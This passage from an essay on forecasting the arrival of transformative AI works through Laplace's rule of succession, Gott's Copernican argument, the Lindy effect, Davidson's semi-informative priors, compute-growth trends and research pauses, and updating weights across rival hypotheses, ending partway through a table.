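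That is a small increase for a whole year of waiting, and Corral's fitted curve levels off soon afterwards. Corral also studied areas with many faults and counted aftershocks together with main shocks. Earthquakes come in clusters, so a long gap suggests the area has entered a quiet period. On a single fault under steadily rising stress, a long wait could still mean that the next earthquake is closer, as most people expect.

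Seismologists could tell whether a longer wait since the last earthquake meant a longer wait until the next one in their catalogues, because they had many completed intervals between earthquakes to measure. There are no such intervals for transformative AI, so whether a forecaster's expected remaining wait grows or shrinks as years pass depends on the assumptions behind the forecast.

### Laplace's rule

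Some forecasters have tried to assume as little as possible and rely only on how long people have been working on transformative AI. Two centuries ago, Pierre-Simon Laplace studied the same kind of problem. He asked how likely the sun is to fail to rise tomorrow if all you know about the universe is that it has risen on each of the last N days.

Laplace treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance p of failure, and took every value of p from 0 to 1 to be equally likely at the outset. Each sunrise counts against the high values of p. After N sunrises, the average value of p is:

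1/(N + 2)

For AI, each trial is a year of research and the unusual outcome is the arrival of AGI. Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, applied the rule this way and then criticised it. The field of AI is usually dated to a 1956 conference at Dartmouth College, so by 2020 there had been 64 years without AGI. The rule gave a 1/66 chance of AGI in the next year and about a 20% chance by 2036.

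A "trial" could be any length of time, and the choice changes the forecast. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) describes two hypothetical seismologists in a region that has had no earthquake for a decade. Ada treats the decade as one trial and gives a 2/3 chance that the next decade will be quiet too. Byron treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 11/21, or 52%. They have the same evidence but started from different beliefs. Before seeing any data, Ada thought a quiet decade had a 1/2 chance, while Byron thought it had a 1/11 chance.

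With shorter and shorter trials, the answer for the earthquakes approaches 1/2. Sevilla and Erdil recommend using this limit. If an event has not happened in T years of observation, the chance that it still won't happen in the next t years is:

1/(1 + t/T)

This formula also follows from a simple model in which longer waits need longer descriptions and so start out less likely. The falling-hazard forecast in the table above uses this formula with T equal to ten years.

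At the end of 2026, 70 years after the Dartmouth conference, the corrected rule gives a 10/80, or 12.5%, chance of arrival in the next decade. After ten more years without arrival, the chance for the following decade would be 10/90, or 11.1%. The median remaining wait always equals the time already spent waiting, so it would grow from 70 years to 80, and the median arrival date would move back twenty years, from 2096 to 2116.

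The choice of time unit matters much less now than it did in 1956. For the decade after 2026, Laplace's original rule gives an 11.1% chance of AGI with ten-year trials and 12.3% with yearly ones. A commenter on Davidson's forum post, *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)*, defended the rule for this reason. Davidson replied that the unit stops mattering only once so much time has passed that, under the rule, AGI would very probably have arrived already. In 1956, the rule would have given a 91% chance of AGI within ten years with yearly trials, and 99% with monthly ones. The commenter noted that the people at Dartmouth were very optimistic, but Davidson doubted that they were that optimistic.

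These rules also assume that the event will happen eventually, which Sevilla and Erdil say is true of all such rules. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) discusses the same flaw when a run of identical results is used as evidence for a scientific law. However many times the law has held, Laplace's rule makes it certain that an exception will eventually turn up. The statistician Harold Jeffreys thought this couldn't be right, since people are often confident that a law holds without exception.

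Setting aside some probability that AGI is impossible does not fix Laplace's rule. Davidson tried giving 20% to the hypothesis that AGI is impossible and 80% to Laplace's rule. Laplace's rule assigns a high probability to early success, so decades of failure were strong evidence against it, and by 2020 the probability that AGI is impossible had risen above 90%. Few people who use Laplace's rule for AI would accept that conclusion.

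### Gott's argument

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached the same formula as Sevilla and Erdil without mentioning trials. In 1969 he visited the Berlin Wall, then eight years old, and reasoned that there was nothing special about the moment of his visit. The visit was equally likely to come at any point in the Wall's lifetime, so there was a 50% chance that it came in the middle half. If it did, the Wall would last for between a third and three times its current age, or another 2.7 to 24 years. The Wall fell 20 years later.

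Gott's argument gives a chance of 1/(1 + Y) that something will last at least another Y times its present age. Setting Y equal to t/T gives the corrected version of Laplace's rule. Gott usually quoted a 95% range for the remaining lifetime, from 1/39 of the present age to 39 times it. If we apply this range to the 70 years of AI research without transformative AI, arrival falls between 2028 and about the year 4756.

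The physicist Carlton Caves, in *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008), thinks Gott's argument goes wrong when it is applied to something whose age you know. He agrees that if you pick something at random from everything now in progress, and you don't know its age, it has a 50% chance of being in the first half of its life. But once you know its age, he says, you should compare it only with other things of that age, and how much longer those last depends on how lifetimes are distributed. You condition your original distribution of lifetimes on the age reached, as a forecaster does after a year without transformative AI. This gives Gott's answer only if, in the original distribution, the probability of a lifetime T was proportional to 1/T².

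Gott also had a Bayesian argument that seems to produce that shape without any knowledge of how long things last. It starts with equal probability for every order of magnitude, which makes the probability of a lifetime T proportional to 1/T. It multiplies this by another 1/T because the longer something lasts, the less likely you are to catch it at its present age. Caves objects that a long-lasting thing is also more likely to be in progress when you look, so the two effects cancel. He accepts Gott's rule only when we know nothing about the time scales involved.

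Gott's supporters can point to some successful tests. He predicted how long the 44 Broadway and off-Broadway plays running on 27 May 1993 would stay open, and the 42 that had closed by 2016 all did so within his 95% ranges. But those ranges were so wide that anyone could have succeeded with them. Caves's *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000) gives the range for the musical *Cats* as 100 days to 415 years.

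So Caves proposed a harder test, for which he collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department in 1999. Gott's rule gave each dog a 50% chance of living to twice its age. Six of the dogs were over ten, and Caves offered to bet $1,000 on each of them that it would not live that long, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour. Gott could expect to win $3,000 overall if his rule was right. He declined, saying that he didn't do bets and that his rule applied only to a dog chosen at random from the whole list. All six dogs had died by 2008, so Gott would have lost $6,000.

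Gott was right about a dog picked at random, but that defence doesn't help someone forecasting AI, who has a single case and knows its age.

### How ignorance produces a longer wait

The Lindy effect is the pattern in which the longer something has lasted, the longer we should expect it to continue. Nassim Taleb gives the example of a book that has been in print for forty years, which we should expect to stay in print for another forty. If it survives ten more years, we should then expect it to last another fifty.

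Taleb explains the Lindy effect by saying that some things grow more robust with age. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, shows that it can also appear when a thing stays the same, or even becomes more fragile, as long as the forecaster doesn't know how large the hazard is.

Ord begins with a constant hazard k. If the forecaster knows k, the survival function is e^(−kt) and there is no Lindy effect. Now suppose the forecaster knows only that k lies somewhere between 0 and some maximum K, with every value equally likely. The forecaster's survival function is the average of all the possible curves:

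S(t) = (1 − e^(−Kt)) / (Kt)

As t grows, e^(−Kt) approaches zero and S(t) comes close to 1/(Kt), which halves when t doubles. The median remaining wait is therefore about equal to the time already waited, as it was for Laplace and Gott, and the forecaster's hazard falls as 1/t.

Ord gives the example of a radioactive atom with an unknown half-life. The longer the atom lasts, the less likely it is to be a kind that decays quickly, so an observer rightly expects a longer wait before it decays, even though the atom itself has not become more stable.

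Most people would object that the chance of inventing AI in a given year has surely gone up since 1956. A reader's comment under *Limitations of Laplace’s rule of succession*, an essay on the rule's flaws, makes this point about technology in general. Ord's next step shows that a rising hazard may not be enough to remove the effect. Let the hazard be k × t^β, where β is a known power and k is again unknown, with every value from 0 to K equally likely. After a long wait, the survival function is close to:

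(β + 1) / (K × t^(β+1))

This is still a power law, so the remaining wait still grows with time. If the hazard rises in a straight line (β = 1), S(t) falls as 1/t², and the median remaining wait is 41% of the time already waited. The rising-hazard forecast in the first table had a hazard of this form, but its wait shrank from 10 years to 4.1 because the forecaster knew the slope of the line. For someone who doesn't know the slope, each year without arrival is evidence that it is shallower than they thought. After a long enough wait, this evidence affects the forecast more than the rise in the hazard does, so the median remaining wait grows.

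Exponential growth is different. If the hazard is k × e^(gt), the survival function after a long wait is close to:

g / (K × (e^(gt) − 1))

This distribution has an exponential tail, and Ord concludes that the Lindy effect disappears. The remaining wait grows at first, then levels off at the time it takes the hazard to double. Ord suggests this is why people don't show the Lindy effect, since a person's risk of dying rises exponentially with age in later life.

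All three results follow from one rule. The rule assumes that the hazard is proportional to the effort being put in, and that the forecaster has no idea how much effort AI requires. After a long wait, the median arrival date is then when cumulative effort will be double what it is now.

### What growing effort does to the AI forecast

The computing used in AI research and the number of AI researchers have both grown very fast, and Davidson's 2021 post gave this growth as a reason for higher probabilities over the next few decades. The table applies Ord's formulas to three assumptions about how the hazard has grown since 1956, and its five-year doubling time is invented.

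| Hazard since 1956 | Median wait at the end of 2026 | Median wait at the end of 2036, if no arrival | Chance of arrival, 2027–2036 | Chance of arrival, 2037–2046, if none before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 70 years | 80 years | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| Rising in a straight line | 29 years | 33 years | 23% | 21% |
| Doubling every five years | 5 years | 5 years | 75% | 75% |

The forecasters in all three rows have seen the same 70 years of failure and know equally little about how hard AI is to build. Nobody should adopt the 75% as it stands, because all three rows assume that AI is certain to arrive eventually. But the table shows that a forecaster can learn little from the elapsed time without first deciding how the hazard grows. In the bottom row, the forecaster should keep predicting that transformative AI is five years away, however long the wait has already been.

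A second commenter on Davidson's post got the same result from Gott's argument. More people take an interest in AI forecasts as AI gets closer. If their number grows exponentially, a person picked at random from all of them, past and future, will probably live near the end of the wait, and the median person lives one doubling time before AI arrives. Caves's objection applies here too, since AI forecasters know what year it is. Ord's derivation doesn't depend on picking anyone at random.

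Whether the bottom row applies to AI depends on how growing effort affects the chance of success. Suppose every hour of research or computing has the same small chance of producing transformative AI. Then the hazard grows as fast as the effort does, and there is no Lindy effect. But it may instead be each doubling of effort that has the same chance, whether from five hundred researchers to a thousand or from a thousand to two thousand. Steady exponential growth would then produce the same number of doublings every year, so the hazard would be constant but unknown, as in the top row, and the Lindy effect would return in full. Davidson counts in doublings when he replaces calendar years with computing power.

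The growth in effort may also stop. Suppose effort has doubled every five years and then levels off. The total effort so far then equals about 7 years of work at the new steady level, so the median wait rises from 5 years to about 7. After that, it grows by a year for every year without arrival. A forecaster who uses the bottom row should therefore watch investment in AI closely, because the median wait stays constant only while effort keeps growing at the same rate.

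Ord adds that the Lindy effect lasts only if the forecaster thinks k could be arbitrarily close to zero. This matters for optimists about AI, because someone who is sure that AI can't be harder than a certain amount has set a minimum hazard above zero. The expected remaining wait then stops growing after a while if the hazard is constant, and eventually shrinks if the hazard grows exponentially.

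### When elapsed time is a poor guide

The corrected rule gives a building that opened a month ago a 50% chance of collapsing within the next month. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* makes the same point about Laplace's rule with the Gherkin, a London skyscraper finished in 2003. The rule gave the Gherkin a 50% chance of collapsing in its first year, and after 19 years it still gave a 1 in 21 chance of collapse in the next. The essay argues that the rule nearly always overestimates the chance of something unprecedented, because it ignores what people knew at the start.

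Issawiki's *Laplace's rule of succession argument for AI timelines* defends the rule. People have seen many buildings stay up, and they should use that evidence when judging a new one. Someone who had never seen a building would be wrong to expect a collapse, but the mistake would be reasonable. This is a fair reply, but it justifies the rule only for people who have nothing to compare their case with. AI forecasters can at least look at how long other ambitious technologies took, and Davidson uses that record to replace the 50% with a far lower starting chance.

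The commenter who defended Laplace's rule suspected Davidson of counting the same evidence twice. If AGI looks especially ambitious only because 65 years of work have failed to reach it, a forecaster who picks a low starting probability for that reason and then updates on the 65 years lowers the probability twice for the same failure. Davidson replied that the goal would have looked ambitious in 1956 too, since AGI would automate nearly all labour. But he conceded that knowing about the failure might have influenced the range he chose, which is a risk for anyone who sets a starting probability in hindsight.

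The choice of start date is another weak point. Davidson found that Laplace's rule gave a 7% chance of AGI by 2036 if the count started in 1800, at the industrial revolution, 20% if it started in 1956, and 43% if it started in 2000, around when computing power comparable to the brain's may have become affordable. The start date also affects how much the forecaster should revise. Under the corrected rule, a start in 2000 gives a 28% chance of AGI in the decade after 2026. If AGI doesn't arrive in that decade, the chance for the following decade falls to 22%. With a start in 1800, the chance is 4%, and the same ten-year wait barely changes it.

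*Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* suggests starting the count when the event first became much more likely. Nuclear war, for example, was impossible until two countries had nuclear weapons. If no date stands out, the essay recommends averaging the results from several plausible dates. For the decade after 2026, giving equal weight to start dates of 1800, 1956 and 2000 produces a probability of about 15%. This is a sensible compromise, but the forecaster still has to decide which dates are plausible, and the result depends heavily on the latest one.

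The strongest objection is that people usually know something more useful than age. Laplace recognised this, according to *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*. Caves imagines a baseball fan using Gott's rule to tell the parents of a month-old baby that it has a 2.5% chance of dying before tomorrow's game, and then to tell a 60-year-old that he has a 50% chance of reaching 120. Both predictions are absurd because everyone knows roughly how long people live. Even rough knowledge can beat the rule. In 1996, the Chicago White Sox had not won baseball's World Series since 1917. Gott's rule gave them a 10% chance of winning by 2005, the year they did win, while giving every team an equal chance each year made it 26%.

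Ord partly defends the estimate that something will last as long again as it already has. Suppose you guess, at every age of a person's life, that they will live as long again. Across a whole population, half of these guesses will be too low and half too high, whatever the pattern of lifespans. But for human beings the guesses are very inaccurate, since you would guess that a five-year-old has five years left and an 80-year-old has 80. Ord recommends the estimate as a starting point for someone with little other information, and expects better methods to replace it as information comes in.

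Forecasters now have a great deal of information about AI besides the length of the wait. Davidson's framework deliberately ignores how capable AI already is, which he listed as a weakness in 2021. He thought it made his near-term probabilities too high, because the best systems were still nowhere near AGI. By the end of 2026, AI has met at least one published definition of AGI and speeds up AI research itself, so ignoring its capabilities is now more likely to make the near-term probabilities too low. A forecaster who relied only on the 70 years since Dartmouth would give AGI a 12.5% chance of arriving in the next decade at either level of capability.

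## Counting research effort instead of calendar years

We learn more from a year without transformative AI if researchers tried many things that year. When computing power grows fivefold in a year, they can try many things that were not feasible before, and in a quiet year they try few. Laplace's rule with yearly trials counts each of these years as one failure, even though the amount of research differs.

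*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), the full report that criticised Laplace's rule, shows how to base a forecast on the amount of research done instead of the number of years passed. It forecasts the arrival of AGI, defined as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than the human would cost. Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since received one letter a year, giving the amount of research done and whether AGI has arrived. A "semi-informative prior" is the forecast this person should make, using common sense and the history of other technologies but knowing nothing about how good AI has become.

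### The four inputs

The forecaster first picks a start date, from which failures begin to count. Davidson mostly uses 1956. The second input is the first-trial probability, p, which is the chance that the very first trial produces AGI. The third is the number of virtual successes, v, which sets how firmly the forecaster holds to that first guess. The fourth is the definition of a trial, which can be a calendar year or some amount of research. After n failed trials, the chance that the next one succeeds is:

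v / (v/p + n)

With p at 1/100 and one virtual success, the forecaster starts as if she had already seen 100 trials, one of which succeeded. After 100 real failures she has one success in 200 trials, so her estimate falls from 1/100 to 1/200. If she starts instead with ten virtual successes in 1,000 virtual trials, the same 100 failures bring her to ten in 1,100, and her estimate falls only to 1/110. Laplace's rule is the special case with two virtual trials, one of them a success.

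Davidson chose v by asking which revisions seem reasonable. With v at 0.1, fifty failures would cut an estimate of 1/100 to 1/600. That cut is too large, because fifty failures in a row are not very surprising if the annual chance is 1/100. With v at 10, the estimate hardly moves after a hundred failures, which would be reasonable only for someone who already knew quite precisely how hard AGI was. He settled on values between 0.5 and 1, usually 1.

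The first-trial probability matters most and is the hardest to pin down. Davidson looked at four groups of comparable cases:

- Ambitious technologies that a scientific field set out to build. His 11 examples took a median of 75 years, but all of them succeeded, so he adjusted for the missing failures. His estimates ran from 1/300 to 1/50 a year.
- Technologies that transformed work and society. He counted two, the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions, and concluded that p should be below 1/130.
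- Other ambitious technologies that scientists are working on now. A p above about 1/100 would, by the same reasoning, predict far more breakthroughs than people should expect.
- Well-known mathematical conjectures, which mathematicians had been resolving at a rate of about 1/170 a year.

He called all four arguments fairly weak. His range was 1/1000 to 1/100, and his central estimate of 1/300 implies a 25% chance of AGI within a century of starting.

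Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an explainer from a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives a different figure, 4%, as Davidson's best guess for the first-trial probability. That appears to be his result for AGI by 2036, copied by mistake. A first-trial probability of 4% would have meant even odds of AGI by 1980, and it would have raised his estimate for 2036 from 4% to 15%.

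### What the failures up to 2020 could rule out

With one virtual success, yearly trials and a start in 1956, the formula gives these results:

| First-trial probability | Chance of AGI in the first 16 years | Chance from 2020 to 2036, after 64 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 94% | 20% |
| 1/50 | 25% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 14% | 9% |
| 1/300 | 5% | 4% |
| 1/1000 | 1.6% | 1.5% |

Someone who was optimistic in 1956 should have become much less so by 2020, after 64 years without transformative AI. A pessimist who started with a 1/1000 chance per year would have expected those 64 failures, and so had almost nothing to revise.

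Davidson concluded in *Report on Semi-Informative Priors* that the failure to develop AGI between 1956 and 2020 tends to rule out a probability above 15% for AGI by 2036, but doesn't justify one below 5%. A forecaster who goes below 5% must either have thought from the outset that AGI would probably take centuries or be relying on other evidence, such as the limits of current systems. The 15% limit is less firm than the 5% one, because a forecaster who starts counting failures in 2000 instead of 1956 leaves most of them out.

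Nobody had a real chance of building AGI in 1957, because it required several separate advances, so failure that year should not count as evidence against building it later. Accounting for this makes AGI in the 2030s more likely. Davidson tested the effect by requiring several independent goals, each with its own chance of success. He kept the chance of AGI within the first century fixed, so any probability removed from the early years moved to later ones. The chance of AGI by 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two goals and 6.9% with a hundred. The result depends on not knowing how many of the goals people have already met.

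### Choosing a better trial

The problem with counting calendar years is clearest over very long periods. If people have been trying to automate their work since 5000 BC, and each year counts as one trial, the central estimate for the chance of AGI by 2036 drops to 0.2%. But technology changed very slowly for most of that time. When Davidson weighted each year by its economic growth, the nearly seven thousand years before 1956 counted as only 220 trials, and the estimate rose to 2.7%.

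For the modern period he tried two measures of effort. In the first, a trial is a 1% increase in the total number of years that people have spent on AI research, so going from 100 researcher-years to 101 counts as much as going from 10,000 to 10,100. He assumed that this total grows by about 4.3% a year in a typical field and had been growing by 11% a year in AI. These rates give about 4.2 and 10.5 trials a year, so each calendar year of AI research counts as about two and a half years in a typical field. The 64 years to 2020 then count as 159 years of failure, and the 16 years to 2036 count as 40 further chances. The chance of AGI by 2036 is 8%, twice the figure for calendar years, because the extra chances before 2036 raise the estimate more than the extra failures before 2020 lower it.

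In the second, a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computing ever used to train a single AI system. The number of trials in a year is then:

ln(growth factor) / ln(1.01)

A year in which the largest training run grows fourfold counts as ln(4)/ln(1.01), or about 139, trials. A year in which it doubles counts as about 70, and a year without a new record counts as none.

| Definition of a trial | Low estimate, AGI by 2036 | Central estimate | High estimate |
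|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more computing | 2% | 15% | 22% |
| Overall | 1% | 8% | 18% |

The overall figure averages the three versions, with a little weight on AGI being impossible. Versions that made AGI by 2020 likely get less weight in the average. The estimates date from 2021, and some of their assumptions no longer hold.

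### Sixteen years of trials in six

For the computing version, Davidson had to guess the size of training runs by 2036. He assumed computing would become a hundred times cheaper. His cautious guess was that the most expensive run would cost $100 million, and his aggressive guess was $100 billion. He measured growth from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which took about 3 × 10²³ calculations and about $4.6 million to train. The cautious guess gives about 770 trials between 2020 and 2036, and the aggressive one gives about 1,470.

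According to Epoch AI, the largest training run of known size is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations. That is nearly 1,700 times GPT-3's total, or about 746 trials, so AI companies had already used almost all the trials that the cautious guess spread over sixteen years. The true number is probably higher. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that frontier training runs have grown about 10,000-fold since 2020, which makes 926 trials.

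None of these trials has produced AGI on Davidson's strict definition, since people are still better than AI at some cognitive work, such as judging arguments. The six years since 2020 account for 9% of the evidence from failed trials since 1956 if a forecaster counts years, but 18% if the forecaster counts computing, because the increase from a dollar's worth of computing in 1956 to GPT-3 makes only about 4,090 trials.

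A forecaster who counts computing should expect AGI sooner than one who counts calendar years. Comparing their forecasts requires a way to convert computing into research. Davidson estimated that doubling the total number of researcher-years was equivalent to about five doublings of computing. His evidence was that better algorithms had cut the computing needed for an image-recognition test 44-fold, equivalent to about five and a half doublings of computing, while total researcher-years roughly doubled. At his rate, about 21 computing trials equal one ordinary year of research, and the six years since 2020 count as about 44 ordinary years. Starting from a first-trial probability of 1/300, the forecaster who counts computing should give AGI a 1.4% chance in 2027 if training runs grow fivefold again, compared with 1/370, or 0.27%, for the forecaster who counts years.

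Both numbers are far too low to use as forecasts today, because the person in isolation still hasn't heard what AI can do. Their ratio is more useful, because it shows that two people with the same starting beliefs and the same 70 years of failure can give forecasts for next year that differ by a factor of five if one counts calendar years and the other counts research effort.

It has also become harder to decide what to count. Companies reveal less about their training runs, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that there is little data on closed models since early 2025. Davidson would have preferred to count all the computing used in AI research, but chose the largest training run because it was easier to measure. Researcher-years have become a worse measure too. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' spending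 on coding agents was doubling roughly every month. If software does a growing share of the research, a count of human researchers misses more of the effort each year. A forecaster can reasonably pick any of these measures, or average several, but should choose before the year begins, because after a year without AGI it is tempting to conclude that little research was done.

### How fast effort is growing, and when growth must slow

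The growth rates below come from the trends page and from Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, which lists the group's findings from November 2026.

| What is growing | Growth per year | 1% steps per year |
|---|---|---|
| Computing in frontier training runs | 5× | 162 |
| Anthropic's spending on computing | 4× | 139 |
| OpenAI's spending on computing | 3× | 110 |
| Computing power of all AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5× | 92 |
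| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 40 |

Training runs have grown much faster than the supply of chips, partly because companies train for longer, and this can't go on forever. Epoch AI found that the length of frontier runs has grown about 1.4 times a year, and that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense. On current trends, companies will reach that limit around 2027. If run length then stopped growing and no other source of growth replaced it, annual growth would fall from fivefold to 3.6-fold, or 128 trials a year.

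Another part comes from the leading companies taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15–20% of working AI computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI considered a case where their share starts at 20% and their computing power quadruples every year while the world's triples. Their share would reach 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. After that, their computing power could grow only as fast as chip production. To sustain fourfold annual growth, the industry would have to more than double its investment every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. That would be possible only if AI began to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

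Construction times may further slow the growth of computing. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (September 2025) estimates that each tenfold increase in computing adds about a year between planning a project and using it. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost at once, but a large data centre takes one to three years to build and a new chip factory takes four or five. Investors also want to see returns from one step before paying for the next. On this estimate, a trillion-dollar computing cluster would arrive around 2035 instead of 2030, the date implied by the trend alone. The research firm SemiAnalysis has already lowered its 2030 spending forecast, partly because of delays to American data centres, according to EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026).

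Epoch AI's publications differ on the timing, since Epoch still says on its trends page that growth appears set to continue through 2030. But the limits on run length and market share are hard to dispute, and they begin to constrain growth before then. A forecaster should probably expect growth to slow sometime between 2027 and 2030, and keep some probability on AI making the economy grow fast enough to pay for more.

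A slowdown changes a forecast in two ways. Suppose AGI is either easy, with a 20% chance of arriving in a year of fivefold growth, or hard, with a 2% chance. The forecaster considers the two cases equally likely, and within each case, every trial has the same chance of success.

| Growth of the largest run that year | Trials | Hazard if AGI is easy | Hazard if AGI is hard | Probability that AGI is easy, after no arrival |
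|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | 162 | 20% | 2% | 45% |
| 2.5× | 92 | 12% | 1.1% | 47% |
| 1.49× | 40 | 5.4% | 0.5% | 49% |
| None | 0 | 0% | 0% | 50% |

If training runs grow more slowly, AGI is less likely to arrive in any given year, whichever possibility is true, and the forecaster learns less about which one is true from a year without it. If training runs grew only as fast as chips get cheaper, ten years without AGI would contain about 400 trials, no more than two and a half years at the recent pace. In that case, a sceptic in 2040 who pointed to a decade of failure would be wrong to count years instead of trials. An optimist who expected the hazard of the late 2020s to last through the 2030s would also be wrong. Someone who thinks growth will slow around 2030 should put more probability on each year before then than on each year after.

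*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimated how slower growth in computing could delay AI capabilities. The computing OpenAI spends on research and training had grown at a steady exponential rate, and so had time horizon, METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete. In the paper's model, time horizon depends on computing and algorithms, and better algorithms come from experiments that also need computing, so if computing grows half as fast, time horizon does too. Under OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, AI that can complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, as the trend alone implied. At an 80% success rate, the delay was seven years.

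Those dates are outdated because they extended a trend with a doubling time of seven months, and METR now finds a doubling time of about four months. The model also assumes, as Whitfill and colleagues state, that computing is the bottleneck for better algorithms, so it excludes the possibility that AI researchers speed up progress without more chips. A forecaster who thinks that possibility likely should expect a slowdown in computing to cause a shorter delay than the model projects.

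### When people choose to slow down

AGI can also fail to arrive in a given year because people decided not to do the research. Suppose a treaty stopped all AI research throughout 2027. The forecaster would learn nothing about how hard AGI is (the bottom row of the last table), but the expected date would still move later, and by more than after an ordinary year. The forecaster from the start of the report gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2027 and had a median arrival date at the end of 2030.

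| Share of 2027's expected research that takes place | Probability removed | New median | Wait from the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10 points | Middle of 2031 | 3.5 years |
| Half | 5 points | End of September 2031 | 3.75 years |
| None | 0 points | End of 2031 | 4 years |

If nobody does any research in 2027, the forecaster should move every date one year later without rescaling the probabilities. The 10% she had assigned to 2027 moves to 2028. If half the research takes place, she removes half of the 10 percentage points, rescales the remaining probabilities, and moves every date six months later. A pause therefore delays the expected date more than a year of unsuccessful research does, even though it is weaker evidence that the problem is hard.

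These calculations assume that the original forecast did not already allow for a pause. If it did, the forecaster would be counting the same delay twice. The calculations also assume that research restarts where it stopped. During a ban on large training runs, companies might keep building data centres, and the first run after the ban could then be much larger than the last one before it. All the 1% steps in between would happen at once, so the ban would only have delayed those trials.

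Real pauses are seldom so complete. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. The delay was at least six weeks, from November to January, and was mainly meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement, in which Amodei says that no safety or security incident prompted the decision.

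A forecaster should deduct very little for this pause. If the largest run would otherwise have kept growing fivefold a year, six weeks contain about 19 computing trials, or more than a tenth of a year's total. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the AI Futures Project's model puts the resulting delay to dangerous capabilities at a median of only two to three days. That is equivalent to about one trial. The group thinks its model slightly underestimates the delay, but even a week would be small. Anthropic's other research continued during the six weeks. Since the delay also runs into January, 2026 had very nearly a full year of trials, and the pause doesn't excuse a missed forecast for that year.

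Amodei also proposed a less dramatic measure that could matter more, in which companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help develop the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Lifland estimates that the longer wait, if it began in January 2027 and covered every improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and TED-AI by three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a model from Lifland's group and finds that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. Gould and Bostock explain that the delays are this short because researchers carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

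All these estimates come from one family of models, in which AI does more and more of the research. Someone who thinks computing power is the bottleneck would expect a missed training run to delay progress by more than three days. Still, the forecaster should ask how much research the pause prevented, and its announced length can be a very poor measure of this.

The choice of trial can mislead here too. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers agree on common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) notes that Pachocki lists advances outside pretraining among the problems with the idea. Under such a limit, the largest training run might stop growing, and a forecaster who counted only growth in that run would record a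 year with no trials while researchers improved AI by other means.

The reason for a pause also matters. If a company pauses because its models have come alarmingly close to the threshold, the forecaster should treat the pause as evidence that transformative AI is near.

Withheld releases need different treatment, because the company has already trained the model. If the threshold is wide use, a model kept inside the company hasn't met it, and the year was a weaker test than it would have been with a release. If the threshold is the moment a capability first exists, the test took place, but outsiders don't know the result. In the earlier example of a secret arrival, outsiders had an 80% chance of hearing about it, so hearing nothing left about a 2% chance that transformative AI already existed. If companies kept their best models to themselves and the chance of hearing fell to 40%, hearing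 nothing would leave a 6% chance.

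## Shifting weight between rival explanations of the delay

People who disagree about when transformative AI will arrive often disagree about why it hasn't arrived already. Some think today's methods are almost good enough, some think a few major breakthroughs are missing, and others think the problem is far harder than most AI researchers believe. A forecaster who can't rule out any of these explanations can combine the forecasts they imply into a mixture, weighting each by the probability that its explanation is right. After a year without transformative AI, the forecaster has to change the weights, because some explanations made such a year more likely than others did.

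### Ten years without arrival

Suppose that at the end of 2026 a forecaster considers three hypotheses, each with a constant hazard:

- Nearly there: today's methods need only a little more work, and the hazard is 30% a year.
- Missing pieces: AI still needs some major breakthroughs, and the hazard is 6% a year.
- Very hard: the hazard is 0.5% a year.

She gives them weights of 50%, 30% and 20%. Her probability of arrival in 2027 is the weighted average of the hazards:

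0.5 × 30% + 0.3 × 6% + 0.2 × 0.5% = 16.9%

Suppose five years pass without transformative AI. She multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the chance of a five-year wait under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to total 100%.

| Hypothesis | Old weight | Chance of five years without arrival | Product | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly there | 50% | 0.7⁵ = 16.8% | 8.4% | 17% |
| Missing pieces | 30% | 0.94⁵ = 73.4% | 22.0% | 44% |
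| Very hard | 20% | 0.995⁵ = 97.5% | 19.5% | 39% |
| Total | 100% | | 49.9% | 100% |

The 49.9% is the probability the whole mixture gave to five years without arrival, so the wait should not surprise her much, but it should still change her mind about the reason for the delay. The next table continues the calculation.

| End of | Nearly there | Missing pieces | Very hard | Arrival next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
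| 2026 | 50% | 30% | 20% | 16.9% |
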